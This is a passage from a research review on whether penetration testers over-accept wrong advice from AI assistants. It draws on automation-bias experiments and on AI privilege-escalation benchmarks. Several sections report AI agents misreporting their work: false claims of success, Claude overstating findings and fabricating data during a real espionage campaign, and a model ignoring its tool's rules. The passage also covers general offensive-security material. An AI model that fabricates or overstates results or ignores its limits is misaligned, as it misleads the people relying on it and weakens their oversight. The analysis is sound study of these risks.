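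| Planted error | What counts as accepting it | Baseline from testers with no suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| A step that will not work | Trying the step | How often they try the same step |
| A false verdict that no route remains | Ending the search | How often they stop without finding the route |
| A false claim that a step succeeded | Reporting it or building on it | How often they make the same unproven claim |
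| A step outside the scope | Taking the step | How often they leave the scope in the same way |

Suppose that 60% of testers tried a planted dead end when the assistant suggested it. If 50% of testers with no suggestion also tried it, the suggestion raised the rate by only ten percentage points, but if only 5% did, it raised the rate by 55.

The researchers would also record what each tester opened and ran before deciding, how long it took, and what the tester then did. They could ask some testers to write down their own plan before seeing the suggestion, but they should not ask all of them, because writing a plan may itself make people more critical. Assessors who did not know which suggestions a tester had received would grade the final reports for missed routes and unsupported findings. Lijo recommends this kind of blind audit for both assisted and unaided work, because without it a worker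 who skips the checks will just appear to be fast.

These records would show whether the assistant caused errors, but not why testers checked so little. As Lijo points out, people who trust an AI too much and people who have little to lose from its mistakes behave the same way. To distinguish the two groups, the researchers could tell some testers the assistant's true error rate and pay others more for an accurate report. If the testers who knew the error rate checked more, the others had probably trusted the assistant too much. If higher pay led to more checking, the testers had been responding to the stakes. Because the researchers would know the error rate and could time the checks, they could also compare each tester's choices with the rule.

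The most difficult choice is how often the assistant should be wrong. Frequent errors would provide more data, but they would also put testers on their guard and make the assistant unlike one they would use at work. Making errors rarer would require many more testers. Lyell and colleagues estimated that they needed 120 medical students to detect a difference of 25 percentage points reliably, even though every student worked under all three conditions. Experienced testers are harder to recruit than medical students.

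## Do people also accept wrong advice from generative AI?

Pilots can learn from experience how often a cockpit alarm for a single problem, such as low oil pressure, is wrong. A GenAI assistant, however, answers questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, and its tone is a poor guide to its reliability. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), researcher Steven Shaw describes AI as an adviser that "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely treats a subject as outside its area.

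In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, then a model behind ChatGPT, how to treat a patient who had HIV and a fungal infection around the brain. It produced a detailed, well-organised plan containing two recommendations that could have seriously harmed the patient. One was to start HIV drugs quickly, although a randomised trial had found that this increased deaths. When the physicians asked the newer GPT-4 to assess the plan, it approved the plan and cited World Health Organization guidelines in support of early treatment, which those guidelines strongly recommend against. Both models are long out of date, but the example shows why wrong advice can be hard to spot. The bad recommendations read just like the rest of the plan, so only someone who already knew the subject would have noticed them.

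Fluent advice may therefore cause more automation bias than an alarm does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Experiments so far can show whether people accept wrong advice from generative AI, but not whether they accept it more readily than wrong advice from older aids.

### Checking an AI's figures

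The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. One of its main examples is a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a value described as correct "according to the AI", and marked each value as right or wrong. The researchers had in fact chosen the values themselves, and modelled the errors on ones that a language model had made with similar tables. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong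 values.

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions printed on the screen. Many participants apparently judged these last values for themselves and got them wrong, rather than deferring to the AI. They seem to have done the same in another table, where the AI's value was correct but recognising this took some knowledge of emissions accounting. Only 21% of participants accepted that value, whereas people who simply deferred to the AI would have accepted it.

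Bengio and colleagues also leave out that the extra effort did not make people less accurate overall. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked the AI's value as wrong. This made them less willing to disagree with the AI. They flagged fewer values and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others.

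Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already trying their best. Participants with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. However, the researchers only measured these attitudes, so sceptics may also have differed from enthusiasts in other ways that affected their accuracy. Fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey.

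Early experience of the AI made no difference either. Beck's participants handled the later values about equally well whether the first three were correct or wrong. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, cite research in which early interactions strongly shaped later behaviour. Beck's participants did not learn the right answers, so many who started with wrong values may not have realised how badly the AI was doing.

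The experiment does not establish over-acceptance relative to an unaided baseline, because nobody extracted the figures without the AI's suggestions, a gap Beck and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who misunderstood a definition might have copied the same wrong value from the table without help.

### Physicians with faulty ChatGPT advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual resources. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations.

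Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know each physician's group graded the diagnoses and the reasoning. Physicians whose advice included errors averaged 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

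This comparison shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice. But no group worked without AI, so part of the difference may be the benefit of good advice. A second trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, allows a rough estimate of that benefit. Like the first, it tested AI-trained physicians in Pakistan on up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Those with a language model scored 27.5 points higher, after adjustment, than those with conventional resources alone.

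If good advice was worth as much in the first trial, losing it in half of the cases would lower the average score by nearly 14 points, which is the whole observed difference. The physicians may therefore have done about as well on the faulty cases as they would have done alone. This estimate does not prove that the faulty advice was harmless, because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty. The trial is good evidence that the physicians failed to filter out the errors, but it does not prove over-acceptance by the unaided-baseline standard. It also cannot show whether AI training helps, since everyone had received it, only that 20 hours of training were not enough to remove the effect.

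*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation that did include a baseline. Among 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct ones made an accurate decision much more likely.

The clearest evidence on experience comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience therefore considerably reduced the effect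 of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* suggests this may be because experienced surgeons can test AI advice against a framework they already have, whereas trainees may use the advice as their framework. The radiologists saw only a category with no argument for it, so the study does not show how well experience protects against a persuasive explanation.

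In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases of rare blood disease, saw a language model's answers and then tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. Showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. But an unchanged diagnosis may mean that a physician ignored the advice. The physicians also tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so some of them had evidently noticed that something was wrong.

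### Reasoning questions and "cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the best comparison with unaided performance. Participants answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. A well-known question of this type is how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five.

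In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give a short explanation with either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question. People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. People consulted the chatbot on only about half of the questions. Even so, the faulty chatbot lowered accuracy to about 14 percentage points below that of people working alone, which is over-acceptance by the unaided-baseline standard.

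When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people are tempted to give without it. Shaw and Nave treat following such an answer as a sign of "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But their measure would also count someone who thought about the question and reached the same wrong answer before seeing the chatbot's. The experiment is stronger evidence that the chatbot changed people's answers than that it stopped them thinking.

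Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though the chatbot was wrong about half of the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. A tester's confidence after consulting an assistant may therefore be a poor indicator of whether the assistant was right.

Across the questions this very unreliable chatbot answered correctly and those it got wrong, people with access to it still got about 51% right, compared with 46% for people working alone. On these figures, the chatbot would have to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of questions before access to it lowered the average score. This threshold is high partly because people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong.

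The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. They answered fewer questions correctly, with or without the chatbot, but there was no reliable evidence that time pressure made them worse at telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones.

The third study tested whether incentives and feedback would help people resist wrong answers. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender but do not eliminate it.

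| Share of questions answered correctly | Control group | With pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accurate chatbot | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Faulty chatbot | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback raised accuracy with a faulty chatbot by about 15 points, but they raised accuracy without a chatbot by about 22. Compared with having no chatbot, having a faulty one lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and 19 points with pay and feedback. Each participant answered only one question without the chatbot, so this increase in the loss may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the loss shrank. Pay and feedback seem to have made people better at the questions in general, including at rejecting wrong answers, without removing the disadvantage of seeing those answers.

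Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so they cannot say which mattered. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers some evidence that feedback does. When researchers told participants the right answers, participants adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds. The results also suggest that people might not notice subtle signs of unreliability in the advice itself. Such prompt and unambiguous feedback may be uncommon outside the laboratory, according to the paper.

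Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who enjoyed effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a short intelligence test, were less likely to do so.

### When people reject good advice

People also make errors by rejecting correct AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct on 75% of trials. Participants made more errors by rejecting correct advice (20.8% of all trials) than by accepting wrong advice (15.3%). They were still somewhat more likely to reject advice when it was wrong than when it was correct.

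The same experiment varied how much the interface showed about the advice. When it showed the most, participants followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% when it showed the least. But they rejected wrong advice only 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8%. They accepted more advice of both kinds without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The richer interface would therefore look harmful in a study that counted only accepted errors and helpful in one that counted only rejected good advice.

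Physicians also gained less from language models than they could have. In the trial where a language model raised AI-trained physicians' scores by 27.5 points, the model alone still outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, who scored 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. These gaps do not prove that physicians saw the right answer and dismissed it, since some may never have asked for it or may have given the model too little information.

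Testers might be especially prone to such under-use because they are experts. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find it and that the effect is strongest among highly trained people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four asked experts to do tasks that suited their own work. Several of the nine used online workers, who try to finish many small tasks quickly and had no stake in the decisions. The survey suggests that much of the reported automation bias may come from participants who had no incentive to check the AI's advice.

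Expertise and motivation probably reduce over-acceptance, but the evidence is mixed, and neither rules it out. In Beck's experiment, a bonus did not make the online workers more accurate. The radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

Bengio and colleagues write that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The wording of advice also seems to matter. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations, while people relied less on a language model when it expressed its own uncertainty. None of the main experiments here varied accountability, so its effect is harder to assess. Testers may check more than participants in an anonymous online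 task because they have to defend their reports to clients, but when Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel more accountable, it had no significant effect.

### From single questions to a penetration test

Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments could ignore the chatbot, but having it still made them less accurate when it was wrong. This suggests that being free to ignore a wrong suggestion does not protect people from it. The radiologists' results suggest that expertise would reduce the problem for testers but not eliminate it. The percentages do not carry over to testers, because the advice given to the physicians was wrong in half of the cases, as was the chatbot's, and a useful assistant would presumably be wrong less often. Rarer errors do less damage in total, but the aviation experiments suggest that people may also be less alert to them.

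The age of the models in these experiments matters less. The researchers decided when the advice would be wrong, so the answers do not reflect how capable the models were. The kind of error is more likely to matter. A stronger model's own mistakes may be harder to notice than errors planted by researchers. If so, these experiments understate how often people would accept a stronger model's mistakes.

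In most of the experiments, participants were also given the relevant information and asked to judge it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. In a live consultation, suggestions arrive while the physician is still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses. Testers also receive suggestions while they are still investigating, so an early wrong one could influence which parts of a system they examine at all, and an experiment with a fixed set of facts cannot detect that influence.

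A tester's mistakes can also affect the assistant's answers. Schwartz and colleagues describe "falsehood mimicry", in which a language model answers as if a mistake in the user's question were true. When they gave GPT-4 the wrong year for a medical trial, it repeated the wrong year, then listed the trial with the correct one. A tester who is mistaken about how a server works could similarly get a plausible attack path built on that mistake. By the unaided-baseline standard, the assistant would not have caused the original error, but the reasons it gives might make the tester slower to abandon it. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied the errors, so those experiments could not show people and AI reinforcing each other's mistakes.

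Finally, a wrong answer to one question or case in these experiments did not affect the next, whereas a false claim accepted during privilege escalation can affect the steps that follow. How long testers keep acting on a false claim before they question it could matter more than how often they accept one, but none of the experiments measured this.

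## Which wrong suggestions would a tester catch, and which would pass?

Testers usually learn that a step does not work by trying it, but they may get no such warning of a false verdict, a false claim of success or a proposal outside the scope. Published evaluations of AI at privilege escalation record the models' errors, so they can help predict which ones testers would catch. They cannot confirm those predictions, because in most of them no tester had to decide whether to believe the model.

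### How often the models fail

In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) built a benchmark that later studies reused. It consists of 12 practice Linux computers, and the researchers planted one weakness in each. The model starts with an ordinary user's account and has to reach root, the Linux administrator account. A professional tester with seven years' experience attempted the same scenarios. In some runs, the researchers added a hint that named the general area of the weakness.

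Two studies tested newer models on these scenarios. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, tested GPT-4o alongside small models and counted a scenario as solved if the model solved it at least once in three attempts. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, ran each model ten times per scenario and report the newest success rates. Claude Opus 4.7 solved every scenario every time within 20 rounds, where a round is one reply from the model and any commands it runs.

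| Scenarios solved, out of 12 | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Happe and colleagues) | 4 to 8 | 8 to 10 |
| GPT-4o (Probst and colleagues) | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Normann and colleagues) | 12 | – |

The GPT-4 results are now out of date. The professional's score is a weak baseline because it comes from one person, who solved one scenario by recognising a password from an earlier one.

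Opus 4.7 may have made some wrong suggestions despite its perfect score. It reached root within five rounds in only 66.7% of attempts, and some of the later rounds in the other attempts may have been used on steps that failed.

The benchmark also leaves little room for the other three errors. In the study by Normann and colleagues, the software running the test checks for root access itself, so a false claim of success cannot raise the model's score. If the model replies without taking an action, the software prompts it to continue, so the model cannot end the attempt by concluding that no route remains, and every machine has a route anyway. Each attempt takes place on a fresh practice system, with no client whose limits the model could break. The perfect score therefore shows that a recent model can get past its own failed steps on small, known problems, but it is almost no evidence of how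 often the same model would mislead a tester in the other ways.

### Steps that fail in front of the tester

Many of the older models' errors were obvious. Happe and colleagues watched models repeat almost identical commands, overlook passwords they had just displayed and ignore error messages. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept trying to use a permission even though the system replied each time that the account lacked it. Probst and colleagues found similar failings in small models, which also called functions that did not exist and wrote commands so convoluted that they produced nothing. A tester who saw this output would have little reason to keep following the model.

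In *AI-Augmented Ethical Hacking*, Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2024) followed GPT-4o's advice on two practice machines. On the first, the assistant found a password in a very long scan report, which led them to root. On the second, its first suggestions for privilege escalation failed. The researchers then remembered a well-known public reference on the subject, which the assistant could name once they asked about it, and used it to reach root. The failures showed them that the suggestions were wrong, but they needed their own knowledge to find a better one. They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not count good and bad suggestions, so the study has no error rate.

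It seems a fairly safe inference that testers in a real test would try many wrong steps and drop most of them quickly. By the checking rule, this implies little over-acceptance, except for steps that can do damage. In *PenTest2.0* (Al-Sinani and Mitchell, 2025), the model sometimes proposed operations heavy enough to crash a small machine, and a tester would see such a step fail too late to prevent the damage.

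A tester can also be misled when a tool fails to detect its own success. PenTest2.0, a privilege escalation tool built on GPT-4o mini, proposes one step at a time for a person to approve. Al-Sinani and Mitchell tried it in seven configurations on one practice machine. It reached root in all seven but detected this in only four. In the other three, it continued to its limit of ten turns, although the researchers could confirm by hand that it had already succeeded. A tester who relied on the tool to report success would have abandoned a method that worked.

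A step can also fail even when the idea behind it is sound. Probst and colleagues kept a separate category for attempts where the model found the right path but made a small, correctable mistake in the command. Happe and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4-Turbo made a change that would have given it root after a short delay. It checked for the result too early, then spent the remaining 35 rounds on other ideas without checking again. The professional tester, by contrast, checked whether such a change had taken effect before trying to use it.

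Happe and colleagues found that models often wrote commands that discarded error messages. A tester who ran such a command would see an empty result, which could mean that there was nothing to find or that the command had failed. The tester could then reject a sound idea or, worse, treat the result as evidence that the system has no weakness of that kind.

### Verdicts that nothing contradicts

The best evidence about agents that stop too soon comes from a test of a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test the network. The professionals had up to ten hours and reported weaknesses throughout, but most agents signalled much earlier that they had finished. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped in under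 20 minutes and reported four valid weaknesses, while the professionals together found 49 distinct ones.

The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, worked for the full ten hours and did much better. It still missed weaknesses that the professionals found, but when Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four of them, it found each at least once. It could evidently carry out the attacks but had not worked out where to look. Probst and colleagues likewise concluded that small models struggle more to find a weakness than to exploit one. When an assistant reports that no route remains, it may therefore have overlooked one that it could use.

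How much weight such a report deserves depends on the share of existing routes that the assistant finds. If q is the chance beforehand that a route exists, and s is the share of existing routes the assistant finds, then after an unsuccessful search the chance that a route exists is

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

Suppose that half of the machines a tester meets have a route to root, so that q is 50%. GPT-4-Turbo, in its weakest unaided runs, found a third of the benchmark's routes. If a model that weak found no route on a machine, the chance that one exists would fall only from 50% to 40%. Opus 4.7 found two-thirds of the routes within five rounds, so five unsuccessful rounds would lower the chance from 50% to 25%. Twenty unsuccessful rounds would lower it almost to zero.

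On machines like those in the benchmark, a tester would therefore be right to believe Opus 4.7 after 20 rounds. On a client's network, nobody knows s, and the results in Lin's study suggest it can be far lower than on practice machines. The agents in that study used 2025 models, and newer ones may search more thoroughly. But a tester who has watched an assistant solve many practice machines could easily assume it searches a real network just as well.

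Testers also overlook routes when they work without AI. The professional in the study by Happe and colleagues missed three of the 12 scenarios but solved two of those after a hint, so that tester too had mainly failed to look in the right place. In Lin's study, six of the ten professionals found a weakness in one server's control page. None found the same weakness in an older server, because their browsers would not open its page and they gave up. ARTEMIS, which did not depend on a browser, found it.

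We can infer that testers will probably accept false verdicts more often than any other kind of wrong output, because nothing that follows contradicts them. Some of those testers would have stopped anyway, so the assistant would do the most harm when a tester had plenty of time and would otherwise have kept looking. An assistant that keeps searching could also help by finding a route after the tester has given up.

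### Success that nobody reproduces

Lin and colleagues also checked whether reported weaknesses were real. Among the five agent set-ups that reported any weaknesses, between 55% and 82% of findings were valid. Eight of the ten professionals reported only valid findings. On these figures, the agents had a much higher share of invalid findings (14 of 41) than the professionals (2 of 71), though an invalid finding was not necessarily a false claim of success.

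ARTEMIS wrongly reported that it had logged in to a system with a default password. The server had returned a code that normally means a request has succeeded, but it was only sending the agent back to the login page after a failed attempt. Lin and colleagues point out that a person using a browser would have noticed this easily. ARTEMIS had a separate component for verifying findings before it submitted them, but this false finding still got through.

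A similar problem appeared in real attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attackers who used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" while working autonomously. For example, it reported obtaining login credentials that did not work. The report does not give an error rate, and Anthropic has since released newer models, but it shows that false claims of success occur outside the laboratory, even in a campaign that achieved some of its aims.

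Part of the cause may be how models weigh evidence. *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human and AI Based Penetration Testers*, a blog post by the software security company GrammaTech, describes an experiment in which human testers and an AI agent attempted the same simulated attacks. The agent showed stronger base-rate neglect than the humans, meaning it focused on immediate signals and gave too little weight to how common something was in general. An agent with this bias might treat a success code as proof of a login without considering how often servers send that code for other reasons. The post gives no figures, so it offers little more than a possible explanation.

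Whether a tester catches a false claim should depend on whether anyone reproduces the result, and therefore on how hard it is to reproduce. A claim to have reached root is easy to verify, because the tester can take over the session and try something that only root may do, so testers should catch most false claims of this kind. Other claims are harder to verify, because the tester may have to repeat a long sequence of steps or the client may have forbidden the action that would prove the weakness. In such cases the tester has to judge the assistant's evidence, and could accept a persuasive write-up as proof.

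Professionals make very few invalid reports on their own, so nearly every false claim of success they accept would count as over-acceptance when measured against the unaided baseline. Testers may accept fewer false claims of success than false verdicts, yet a larger share of those errors may be due to the assistant, as was the case for students with false alerts in the prescribing experiment. Raw acceptance rates would hide this difference.

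### A step that works but is not allowed

A suggestion that goes outside the scope looks like good advice when it succeeds. There is little evidence on how often assistants make such suggestions. Lin and colleagues saw no agent or professional leave the scope or do anything unsafe, but they had defined the scope as a list of networks, and somebody watched every agent session and could end it at once. Their result suggests that agents can respect a clear list under close supervision, but it does not show what happens when the limits apply to actions rather than networks, or when a tester leaves the agent to work alone.

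Telling a model about a limit does not guarantee that it will keep to it. Al-Sinani and Mitchell gave GPT-4o mini, the model in PenTest2.0, explicit rules, including one against repeating commands that had already succeeded. They report that it sometimes ignored its instructions and acted as if the account had permissions it lacked. However, the model broke the tool's rules, not a client's scope, and GPT-4o mini is old and small.

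Privilege escalation makes scope harder to track because new rights let the tester do more. A password found on one machine may also work on another that the client excluded. A tester would probably notice a suggestion to attack an unfamiliar company's website. But a suggestion to use new rights on an excluded neighbouring machine, or to take a forbidden action on a permitted one, looks much more like the steps before it. Testers are probably more likely to miss these suggestions, especially midway through a long run.

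This is the least certain of the four predictions because it rests on so little evidence about how the errors arise. Testers also have stronger reasons to avoid leaving the scope than to avoid missing a route, because leaving the scope may be a crime and they may have to explain it. If the stakes affect how carefully people check, testers should check scope more carefully than a verdict that no route remains. But they have to think of the scope just when a promising step appears.

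### What testers bring to the decision

Professional suspicion should give testers some protection. In Lin's study, all the professionals examined the output of automated tools and did some validation by hand, but the weaker ones relied too heavily on the tools without validating the results, and so missed opportunities. Lin and colleagues give no counts, but the finding suggests that some testers already relied too heavily on automation before they had assistants that could give reasons for their suggestions.

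Other studies have looked for biases in red teams, groups that imitate real attackers to test an organisation's defences. Gutzwiller, Ferguson-Walter and Fugate (2019), in *Are Cyber Attackers Thinking Fast and Slow?*, analysed what a small group of red-team members said while thinking aloud during an earlier experiment. They found signs of confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs, and of anchoring, in which early information has too much influence on later judgements. They also found that people sometimes based decisions on the single cue that seemed best, without weighing the others. A follow-up, *Exploratory Analysis of Decision-Making Biases of Professional Red Teamers* (2024), examined professionals who took part in a two-day exercise. It again found confirmation bias, along with framing effects, in which the wording of information changes the decision.

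The exercises behind these findings involved defences designed to deceive attackers, and *Are Cyber Attackers Thinking Fast and Slow?* acknowledges that the deception may have caused part of the bias. According to *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions* (2025), earlier studies of this kind relied on small samples or on analysis after the event. The findings show that testers can be biased, but not how often bias changes the outcome of a test.

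If the biases are real, the order of suggestions probably matters, and so does how well they fit what the tester already believes. A tester who suspects that a server has a certain weakness would examine an assistant's false confirmation less closely than a suggestion that contradicted the theory. An assistant that proposes the first attack path might anchor the tester, much as the automatic route did for some of Layton's pilots. But a tester can also fixate on a bad idea without an assistant, and an assistant that proposes something different may help. GrammaTech found that humans and its agent differed in which biases affected them. A disagreement between tester and assistant could prompt a check that neither would have made alone.

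Time pressure probably discourages testers from checking suggestions. According to Lin and colleagues, most penetration tests last one to two weeks, and every hour spent reproducing a result leaves less time to look for other weaknesses. Shaw and Nave's time limit did not clearly worsen people's judgement of the chatbot's answers, but their participants did not have to run a separate check or leave other work undone. A deadline may affect testers mainly by making them skip the check, rather than by worsening their judgement.

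Delegation matters more, because it determines who sees the failures. In PenTest2.0, a person approves each step and can watch it fail. ARTEMIS ran up to eight subordinate agents at once, which was too much work for anyone to follow line by line. When an agent carries out its own steps, it receives the error messages and may correct itself without the tester knowing. The tester then mostly sees claims that the agent succeeded or that the search is over. Quick feedback would still improve the agent's work, but the tester would no longer learn much from it about when the agent is wrong.

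Better models could strengthen this effect. The jump from the early benchmark scores to those of Opus 4.7 shows that models have become much better at getting past steps that fail. Nobody has shown comparable progress on false verdicts or out-of-scope proposals, partly because the benchmark cannot measure them. If visible failures disappear faster than these other errors, the assistant will almost never seem to go wrong. The aviation experiments suggest that people check such an aid less, even though only checking could reveal the errors that remained.

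## What have studies of security analysts, reverse engineers and competition players found?

Security analysts defend systems by reviewing alerts and deciding which are real attacks, often in a security operations centre (SOC). Reverse engineers work out what a program does without its original source code, and competition players break into practice systems to retrieve hidden flags. All three do work that resembles part of a penetration test. An analyst who closes an alert as harmless makes a similar judgement to a tester who decides that no route to higher privileges remains, and in both cases a mistake can stay hidden.

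### When the AI calls an attack harmless

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial in which 167 professional analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. The relevant comparison is between 52 analysts who worked without AI and 56 who saw verdicts and short justifications from Microsoft's phishing agent.

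The agent made no mistakes on the emails that Bono had collected, so he created errors by reversing verdicts and attaching justifications that suited the emails. For instance, he gave a malicious message imitating Microsoft 365 the justification from a harmless Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst saw one attack that the AI had supposedly classified as harmless and one harmless email that it had supposedly classified as malicious. Bono told the analysts who had the AI that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were correct.

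| Share of emails judged wrongly | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, AI right | 18% | 12% |
| Attack, AI wrongly said harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless email, AI right | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless email, AI wrongly said malicious | 48% | 54% |

Analysts with AI missed 46% of the attacks that it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. That 29-percentage-point increase counts as over-acceptance when measured against the unaided baseline. Analysts with AI accepted even more of its false alarms (54%), but those without AI misjudged almost as many of the same emails, and the difference was not statistically significant. Counting accepted errors alone would have made false alarms look like the bigger problem.

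In the prescribing experiment, the pattern was reversed, and false alerts added more errors than missing alerts did. One likely reason is that medical students rarely left out a safe medicine unprompted, whereas analysts without AI already suspected many harmless emails, which left less room for false alarms to add errors. The phishing agent also explained why an email seemed harmless, while the prescribing software only raised no alert. A GenAI assistant that explains why no escalation route remains is more like the phishing agent.

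Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, states that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts without its help. The figure probably comes from Bono's trial, where the ratio was 2.7, but it applies only to attacks that the AI misjudged. In the trial, the AI wrongly cleared one attack in five. At that rate, analysts with AI would miss about 19% of all attacks and analysts without it about 18%, because the AI's apparent help with the other attacks would nearly offset the harm.

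Part of the 29 points may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with AI first saw the five emails it had flagged as malicious, and the attack it had wrongly cleared was among the 20 that followed. Analysts without AI saw their emails in random order. People who have just dealt with the suspicious batch may relax for the rest of the queue, regardless of the AI's verdict on each email.

It is also less clear that the analysts should have checked more. They earned four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email, and their pay also rewarded speed. An analyst who trusted every "not malicious" verdict would average 0.95 points per email, while one who checked perfectly would average 1.15. For some analysts, the extra 0.2 points may not have been worth the time. An employer who would be harmed by a successful attack might still want them to check.

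Bono, who works for Microsoft, the agent's maker, instead argues that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails that the AI judges "not malicious", since they tend to agree with it. The product closes those emails without review. But his data do not show that the review is worthless, because analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared. With an AI that misses a fifth of attacks, ending the review would lower the share caught from about 81% to about 70%. The time saved may justify this loss, especially if the real agent misses fewer attacks. A tester faces a similar loss when an assistant silently discards possible routes and presents only the promising ones.

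### When beginners abandon a right answer

Bono's trial compares groups, so it cannot show whether any particular analyst would have caught an attack without the AI. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) looked at people who had already reached an answer. Thirty-four people classified emails as phishing or legitimate, and 24 people with a computer science background judged whether samples of network traffic showed an intrusion. None of them was a professional analyst. They did half of the task alone and half with a chat assistant, built on Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic, both now long out of date.

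The assistants helped overall. On the intrusion task, people caught 75% of intrusions with GPT-4 and 59% without it, while GPT-4 alone caught 50%. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because everyone did the half without GPT-4 first.

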